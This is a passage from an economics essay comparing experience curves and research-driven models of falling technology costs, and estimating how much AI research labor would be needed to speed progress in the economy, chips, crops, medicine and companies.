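One way to compare the accounts is to see which forecasts costs better. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted six formulas to the early part of each record and used them to forecast the later costs, a test known as hindcasting. The formulas included Wright's and a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year.

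Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and the Wright's law exponent b that Nagy and colleagues measured for each one was close to its yearly cost decline divided by the growth rate of its cumulative production, as expected if the two laws describe the same trend. Forecast errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

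The test gave Wright's law a slight advantage because it used actual production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The margins of error are large in any case. Using data up to 2009 and the steady yearly trend, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

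Later work compared the two laws using more rigorous statistics. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled Moore's law as a trend with permanent random shocks and found that one formula for the size of forecast errors worked across 53 technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used that approach to test Wright's law, which did only slightly better than Moore's. When one law overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

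If production experience were the main cause of falling costs, Wright's law should predict costs clearly better than a yearly trend when production departed from its usual growth. Its small advantage could mean that experience matters little, or that such departures were rare, since cumulative production is a running total that smooths out most booms and slumps. Neither test includes research spending, so they can't show whether research causes the yearly trend.

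### Counting production and research together

Energy economists have tried to settle this by adding research to the equation:

unit cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × K^(−e)

K is a stock of past research, as in the farm studies, and e is the percentage by which cost falls when K rises by one percent. Jamasb (2007) applied such models to several ways of generating electricity. He argues that leaving research out of the model hides its effect and can distort the estimated effect of production.

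In estimates for wind power in Britain, Denmark and Germany, cost falls by 5.4 percent for each doubling of installed capacity and by 12.6 percent for each doubling of the research stock. If both double together, cost falls by 17 percent. An experience curve that omits research would attribute the whole 17 percent to production, three times its estimated effect.

Leaving out production, as the accounting method does, biases the estimate the other way. The wind estimates correspond to a b of 0.08 and an e of 0.19. If production and research grow at the same rate, someone who credits all the progress to research would find an e of 0.27. The conversion from the farm studies, β = 1/e, then gives a β of 3.6 instead of 5.1, which makes the diminishing returns to research look milder than they are.

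These models have the same weakness as the regressions for the whole economy. Production, research and time usually rise together, so a small change in the data or the equation can change how much of the fall in costs is attributed to each. Nagy and colleagues dropped a formula by Nordhaus that combined production with a time trend because, although it fitted past costs well, its forecasts had large, erratic errors. In studies of renewable energy that Lafond and colleagues review, adding a time trend sometimes sharply reduced the estimated effect of production. In one set of results that already included research, the trend absorbed the estimated effect of research instead. Separating these influences requires a period in which production did not grow smoothly.

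### Wartime production

Lafond and colleagues argue that between 1940 and 1945 the American armed forces ordered what the war required, with little regard to cost, so falling prices were not the main cause of rising orders. Production also rose steeply and then dropped, which made its effect easier to distinguish from that of time. Ford's output of one armored car reached 400 a month in September 1943, four months after production began, and had fallen sharply by the following spring. Labor per car kept declining, as one would expect if total past production mattered more than the current rate.

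Lafond and colleagues related changes in cost to changes in cumulative production, with and without a steady time trend. They had monthly figures for labor hours and contract prices, but only one early and one late cost for each of the 523 military products. The table converts their estimates into the fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative production.

| Wartime data | Number of series | Fall per doubling, without a time trend | Fall per doubling, with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the trend |
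|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend contributed about equally. In all three datasets, leaving out the trend overstates the effect of experience, which is the bias Nordhaus described. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because the estimated effect of experience is not statistically significant when the trend is included and disappears if each branch has its own trend. The result also depends on how much of each product companies had made before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. They find that no plausible estimate raises the trend's share above about 70 percent.

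This experiment separates production from time but not from research. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research figures for individual products, although military research grew very quickly during the war. Research that expanded along with a product's output would count as experience, and research that benefited every product would count as part of the time trend. The trend in labor hours, 2.2 percent a month, is also too fast to be ordinary technical progress and probably includes the effect of new machinery. Lafond and colleagues suggest machinery as a reason why labor hours fell so much faster than total costs. Peter Thompson had earlier found that investment in equipment explained most of the productivity gains in building Liberty ships, a standard example of learning from production.

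Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs. The design of Boeing's B-17 bomber was frozen after 134 of the 6,981 planes had been built, and later changes were small. The results therefore describe how quickly a factory learns to make the same thing more cheaply. Packing more transistors onto a chip or breeding a better variety of corn means changing the product itself, and research probably matters more for that.

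### Taking solar panels and batteries apart

Engineers can also avoid correlations by working out which physical changes made a product cheaper and then asking where each change came from. Kavlak and colleagues did this for solar modules, whose cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Their cost equation is roughly:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × share of output without defects)

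Factory costs, which include labor, electricity and equipment, fall as plants get larger. Modules converted 8 percent of sunlight into electricity in 1980 and 15.2 percent in 2012. Over the same period, the typical plant grew from 1 to 1,000 megawatts of modules a year, and the share of modules without defects rose from 75 to 95 percent.

Because these changes multiply each other, Kavlak and colleagues divide the savings using logarithms. Suppose a material's cost per watt falls from $12 to $2 because a factory uses half as much of it at a third of the price. The lower usage accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 6, or 39 percent, of the savings, and the lower price accounts for the other 61 percent.

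They then sort the changes by cause. Improvements that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line count as research, small gains from repeating routine manufacturing count as learning, and gains from larger plants and bulk purchasing count as scale. By these rules, higher efficiency, larger wafers and lower silicon use came from research, and fewer defects came from learning. They split the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. The first two columns of the table show their dollar figures for each period sorted by these rules, and the last shows their overall result, with the remainder under other causes.

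| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning in production | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other causes | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The overall shares mostly describe the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 in savings occurred. But experience curves and β both concern percentages, and in percentage terms the years after 2001 account for about two fifths of the decline. Weighting the periods that way lowers research's share to a little over half and raises scale's share to about 30 percent. Kavlak and colleagues write that scale approached research in importance after 2001, but in their dollar figures scale contributed slightly more than research.

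The small share of savings that Kavlak and colleagues assign to learning depends on how they classify the causes. They acknowledge that routine production may have helped to enlarge wafers and save silicon. If all the savings from those two changes were counted as learning, learning and research would each account for about a third of the total. Even then, much of the savings attributed to factory practice in an experience curve had other causes.

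Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) applied the same method to batteries in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* and attributed more than half of the total decline to research, mainly in chemistry and materials science. Economies of scale came second, according to MIT News. The paper compared cylindrical cells from the late 1990s with similar cells from the early 2010s. In the later cells, a gram of the active material in the cathode, the positive electrode, stored 30 percent more charge and cost less than half as much. Packing more charge into each cell accounted for about 38 percent of the savings, and cheaper cathode materials for another 18 percent.

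These studies attribute a share of past savings to research but don't measure how much research that took, so they give no β of their own. They do suggest that an accounting estimate could be far off. If research produced only a little over half of the progress in solar modules, a β calculated from their whole cost decline would be too low by a factor of almost two. The same correction may not apply to chips, for which no comparable breakdown exists, or to crops, whose yields depend more on the seed than on the number of seeds sold.

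### Adding researchers without adding production

The accounts differ most when a field expands its research but not its output, as would happen if AI systems supplied researchers faster than companies could build factories. On a pure experience curve, the extra researchers would not lower costs, because cost depends only on how many units the industry has made. If only research matters, doubling it multiplies A by 2^r in the long run.

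The wind estimates fall between these extremes. If the research stock doubles while capacity stays the same, cost falls by 12.6 percent, compared with 17 percent if both double. Suppose both have been growing by 10 percent a year. To make cost fall twice as fast, companies could raise both growth rates to 20 percent. If capacity kept growing by 10 percent, the research stock would have to grow by 24 percent a year.

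Production might not stay on its old path, though, because cheaper products sell more. In Nordhaus's model, suppose that extra research cuts cost by one more percentage point a year, that demand rises by one percent for each percent off the price, and that b is 0.32. The extra sales speed up learning, which lowers the price and raises sales again. The total gain is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.32), or about 1.5 points a year, if factories can keep up with demand. If they can't, the gain stays at one point.

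Some technologies improved substantially before anyone sold them, according to work by Funk and Magee that Lafond and colleagues cite. That is hard to reconcile with a pure experience curve, since cumulative production was still close to zero. But large-scale production can make research more worthwhile. A process improvement that saves a dollar per unit is worth $10,000 a year to a plant making 10,000 units and $1 million to one making a million. Lafond and colleagues also cite a study of the chemical industry by Sinclair and co-authors, in which costs tracked production most closely for products that had their own research projects. Sinclair and co-authors argue that production affects the returns a company can expect from research, so production and research tend to rise together.

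Solar companies had a similar incentive. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, produced about 60 percent of the cost decline by encouraging private research, larger plants and learning. This assumes that companies did half of the research and that their research was as effective as the government's. If private research had no effect on cost, the figure would be about a third. AI could make it cheaper for companies to do research on products with small markets, but they would still have to build larger plants, which produced more than a third of the savings in solar after 2001.

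## How much AI research labor does each estimate imply?

AI systems that do research would add to S just as people do, so each field's estimates imply how much AI labor it would take to speed that field up, if research is the only thing limiting its progress.

One human-researcher equivalent is the amount of research a skilled researcher does in a year. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of an AI system around the clock, and each copy does half as much research per hour as a skilled researcher. A year has 8,760 hours and a researcher works about 1,800 of them, so the copies are worth about 2,400 equivalents.

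### From a pace to a quantity of research

Let g be a field's historical growth rate and m the pace multiple, which says how many times faster than g the field is to advance. At an m of 10, the field makes ten years of its usual progress in one year. The idea production function again is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The technology level A can't change instantly, so only more research can immediately raise the growth rate. For the field to progress m times as fast, S^λ must become m times as large, so research effort S must be multiplied by m^(1/λ). If λ = 1, progressing ten times as fast takes ten times the research.

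The faster pace also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. With m × g in place of g, the steady-pace condition requires research to keep growing at β × m × g ÷ λ. With λ at one, β × g is d, the yearly decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measure, so research has to grow at m × d. After T years:

research ÷ research at the start = m^(1/λ) × e^(m × d × T)

When λ is below one, d has to be replaced by β × g ÷ λ.

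At the historical pace of progress, m is one and the formula reduces to research effort growing at rate d. For the American economy, d is 5.3 percent a year, so research effort has to rise 1.7-fold in ten years to maintain that pace. Bloom and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Fitting those ten years of progress into one year makes m 10 and T 1. The exponent is still 0.53, because the same discoveries get used up either way. Research effort has to jump 10-fold at the start of the year and reach 17 times its original level by the end.

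If λ is one, a given amount of progress takes the same total research at any speed. Ten years' worth of American TFP growth takes about 13 times the research now done in a year, whether that work is spread over ten years or one.

### What each field would need

The table applies the formula with λ = 1 and takes d and β from the 2017 working paper. All research figures are multiples of today's level. The last column is 2^β, the factor by which research has grown once the technology level has doubled at a steady pace.

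| Field and count of research | d | β | To hold the pace for ten years | To fit ten years' progress into one | To double the technology level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 1.7 | 17 | 11 |
| Chips, baseline | 6.8% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20 | 1.15 |
| Corn, seeds only | 9.9% | 7.2 | 2.7 | 27 | 147 |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection | 6.2% | 4.5 | 1.9 | 19 | 23 |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection | −1.3% | −0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.5 |
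| All cancers, publications | 0.6% | – | 1.1 | 11 | – |
| Breast cancer, trials | 10.1% | – | 2.7 | 27 | – |
| Listed companies, sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 30 | 2.1 |

The online appendix to the 2020 version of Bloom and colleagues' paper implies a d of 5.1 percent and a β of about 3.1 for the economy. These values leave the 17 unchanged and lower the 11 to about 9.

There is no β value for medicine, but the pace calculation needs only d. The calculation assumes that research productivity falls by the same percentage for each year of life gained, regardless of how quickly those years are gained.

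The cotton row is not a usable forecast because a β of −0.9 means each advance speeds up the next. If research rose tenfold and stayed there, the equation would give infinite yields in less than eight years. The figure for all cancers is also fragile, since counting trials instead of publications raises it to 17.

The multiples for the economy can be roughly converted into numbers of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu count about 2.2 million researchers in the United States in 2017, or 1.4 percent of the labor force. If that number stayed the same, AI systems would have to do the work of about 35 million researchers by the end of the compressed year, which would take about 14 million copies of the system described above. Just holding the old pace for a decade would require AI systems to do the work of 1.6 million researchers by the tenth year, about 40 percent of all the research then under way.

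These totals assume that American growth depends only on American research. If it also depends on research abroad, the 17-fold rise applies to a much larger base. The appendix shows that the number of researchers in OECD countries has risen 3.4-fold since 1981. With China and Russia included, the number rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues report that such broader counts give a similar or larger decline in research productivity, so the multiple would probably not shrink to offset the larger base.

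### Why β separates the fields and the pace calculation does not

The last column of the table ranges from 0.5 to 147, but the column for ten years' progress in one ranges only from 9 to 30. The ranges differ because a doubling is the same target for every field, whereas ten years' progress depends on how fast each field advanced in the past.

For chips, that means about 33 times as many transistors. For the economy it means 16 percent more TFP, and for corn 15 percent more bushels per acre. At the historical pace, chip density doubles in two years, so a d of 6.8 percent has little time to compound. TFP takes 46 years to double, long enough for a d of slightly over 5 percent to compound to a factor of 11.

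The values of d are also close together because d equals the growth rate of research when progress is steady, and in most rows research grew by 4 to 9 percent a year. A field with a high β improved more slowly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that airplane speed is such a field, and perhaps education is too.

The pace column therefore partly reflects how fast governments and companies hired researchers. It's the right column for estimating what it would take to repeat past progress at a faster pace. For a fixed target, such as doubling crop yields, β matters far more. The research needed to reach a fixed target at a faster pace is the product of the two requirements. Doubling TFP at ten times the old pace would take 4.6 years and require about 106 times today's research by the end. Doubling chip density at ten times its old pace would take about ten weeks and require 11.5 times today's research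 by the end.

### If AI labor arrives on its own schedule

AI labor is unlikely to follow the path that a steady pace requires. Suppose instead that research in a field jumps 10-fold and then stays there. With λ at one, the amount of progress after T years, measured in years at the old pace, is:

ln(1 + 10 × d × T) ÷ d

In the first year, progress would total 8.0 years' worth for the economy, 7.6 for chips and 6.7 for listed companies. After ten years, the totals would be only about 35 for the economy, 30 for chips and 22 for listed companies, because the easier discoveries run out.

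AI labor could also keep growing. If research effort grows at a constant rate for long enough, the pace multiple settles at that rate divided by d. Research effort that tripled every year would grow at a continuous rate of 1.1 and could eventually sustain about 21 times the old pace in the economy, 16 times in chips and 10 times at listed companies.

The effect would be small at first if AI does little of the research today. If AI labor equaled 1 percent of human research today and tripled every year, total research would not quite double in four years. It would reach ten times today's level a little after six years.

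### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and recalculates the research needed to fit ten years of progress into one. Each uses a case that shows the effect clearly, and the rows are ordered from the largest effect to the smallest.

| Assumption | Case | Research multiple | Changes by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ of 0.5 instead of 1 | US economy | 17 → 180 | 10.5 |
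| Decline caused by passing time instead of past progress | Listed companies | 30 → 11 | 2.7 |
| λ of 0.75 instead of 1 | US economy | 17 → 37 | 2.2 |
| Output measured by sales per worker instead of sales | Listed companies | 30 → 16 | 1.9 |
| Research counted by trials instead of publications | All cancers | 11 → 17 | 1.6 |
| Research on seeds only instead of seeds and protection | Corn | 19 → 27 | 1.4 |
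| Wage deflator growing one point faster | US economy | 17 → 15 | 1.1 |

The initial jump in research labor depends on the duplication parameter λ. It is 10-fold when λ is 1, about 22-fold when λ is 0.75 and 100-fold when λ is 0.5. The growth that follows hardly changes, because it depends on the ratio of β to λ. When λ is below 1, making ten years' progress in one year also takes more researcher-years than making the same progress at the old pace, about 2.2 times as many at 0.75 and ten times as many at 0.5.

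These two values are illustrations, and the evidence on λ is poor. Fort and colleagues find that the response of patents to research spending was 0.48 in the 2010s, but for single companies rather than whole fields. If λ were 0.48, ten times the pace would take an initial jump of about 120-fold. With the average λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use for AI software, it would take a jump of only about 5-fold.

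A 10-fold increase in research labor is probably too small to suddenly speed up a whole field, because the case for a λ of one assumes that research grows slowly. AI copies would have to coordinate better than human researchers do to avoid repeating each other's work.

The formula assumes that research productivity falls because of past progress. If it instead falls because regulation gets stricter or companies become more bureaucratic, it will fall by the same amount each year however fast the field moves. Making ten years' progress in one year would then involve only one year of decline, so the economy would need 10.5 times today's research instead of 17 times, and listed companies would need 11 times instead of 30. None of the accounting estimates separate these two causes, because progress accumulated as time passed.

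The amount of research needed depends on how output is measured. Listed companies need from 16 times today's research, if output is measured by sales per worker, to 43 times, if by employment. Switching the target from ten years of percentage growth to ten of the usual yearly gains in absolute terms has much less effect, lowering the economy's multiple from 17 to about 14.

The multiple depends on how research is counted. For chips, the variants that Bloom and colleagues report give a multiple of 16 on the narrow count and 21 on the broad count with conglomerates halved. A narrower count can also raise the multiple while shrinking the base. Corn needs 27 times today's seed researchers on the narrow count, or 19 times a larger group on the broad one, so the absolute amount of AI labor differs less than the multiples do.

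The multiples depend on the deflator used for research spending. When Bloom and colleagues add a percentage point a year to wage growth, each multiple falls by about 10 percent. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead of wages gives multiples of 16 for the economy, 18 for chips, 24 for corn seeds and 28 for listed companies.

This ranking applies to ten years' progress at ten times the old pace. For holding the old pace, λ hardly matters, and the choice between the narrow and broad counts of research matters more. That choice also matters more over longer periods, because errors in d compound. Fitting 30 years of corn progress into three would take 195 times today's research on the narrow count and 64 times on the broad one, a threefold difference that is larger than the effect of lowering λ to 0.75.

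The choice of deflator considerably changes how much research a fixed target requires, though it matters least for pace. With the faster-growing wage series, β for the economy is 2.5, and doubling TFP takes about 6 times today's research instead of 9 to 11 times.

### How this compares with other work on AI

Chan and colleagues use the same equation for AI software, so their parameters can be put on the same scale. A λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 mean that research has to rise about 1.65-fold for each doubling of software efficiency. That puts software between chips, at 1.15-fold, and listed companies, at 2.1-fold.

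The tenfold speedup that Chan and colleagues calculate doesn't need an initial jump in research, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers. The US economy has no comparable feedback at its measured β. Doubling TFP might raise output about threefold once companies invested in more capital, but keeping progress steady over that doubling takes around ten times as much research.

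Chips are the clearest case in the table where a similar feedback could occur. Doubling transistor density requires only about 15 percent more research. If computing power rose in step with the number of transistors, the new chips could run up to twice as many AI researchers. That would be more than enough to do the extra research, but only after factories had made the chips and data centers had installed them.

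Suppose a listed company permanently doubles its research, on top of its usual growth. With the estimates for sales per worker from the company records (a d of 4.5 percent and a β of 1.1), the formula puts sales per worker about 18 percent higher after five years than without the doubling. The patent estimates of Fort and colleagues imply a gain of about 3 percentage points.

Part of the gap comes from λ. With λ at 0.5, the formula gives a gain of about 8 percent. The accounting method also attributes all of a company's growth to its own research, while the patent estimates include only the growth that patents predict. The true effect is probably between the two, which would mean the table's multiples for companies are too low.

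### Trials, growing seasons and factories

The formula treats research as a single quantity that AI can expand at will. But each effective researcher in these data comes with the usual equipment and materials. If AI increased only the labor, the labor would have to rise by much more. For example, if labor and equipment each have a weight of one half in research effort, a 17-fold rise in effort with equipment fixed would take about 290 times as much labor.

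Tasks that AI can't do would set a stricter limit. Suppose research consists of many tasks that a project needs in fixed proportions, and that AI can do 80 percent of them. Even if every human researcher moved to the remaining 20 percent, research could rise at most 5-fold, however many AI copies were running. For a 17-fold rise, AI would have to do at least 94 percent of the tasks. The 30-fold rise for listed companies would require almost 97 percent.

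The effect of delays depends on whether projects build on one another. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials that can't be shortened. If AI makes the other four years of work ten times faster, the total falls only to 6.4 years. A company could still start ten times as many drugs at once, and if it could find ten times as many patients, approvals would rise 10-fold once the trials ended. But if each new drug depended on the results of the previous trial, the pace would rise only about 1.6-fold.

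Plant breeding depends on earlier results in this way, because breeders choose the parents of each generation from the best plants of the last one. Even if they used tropical fields in winter to grow three generations a year, ten rounds of selection would take more than three years. Farmers in the Corn Belt also plant corn only once a year. To get ten years of yield growth in one, they would need seed next spring that improved on this year's by as much as a decade of breeding used to bring.

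Ten years of progress in chips is about five doublings of transistor density. Fitting them into one year would require a new manufacturing process about every ten weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build. Part of the progress may also come from production experience, which AI researchers alone would not supply.

The historical estimates already reflect these constraints, but only at past growth rates. Over the decades the data cover, laboratories, test fields and factories expanded along with the number of researchers. A d of 5 or 10 percent a year therefore describes research whose labor and other inputs grew together. If AI labor rose 17-fold within a year, most of those inputs would grow far more slowly.
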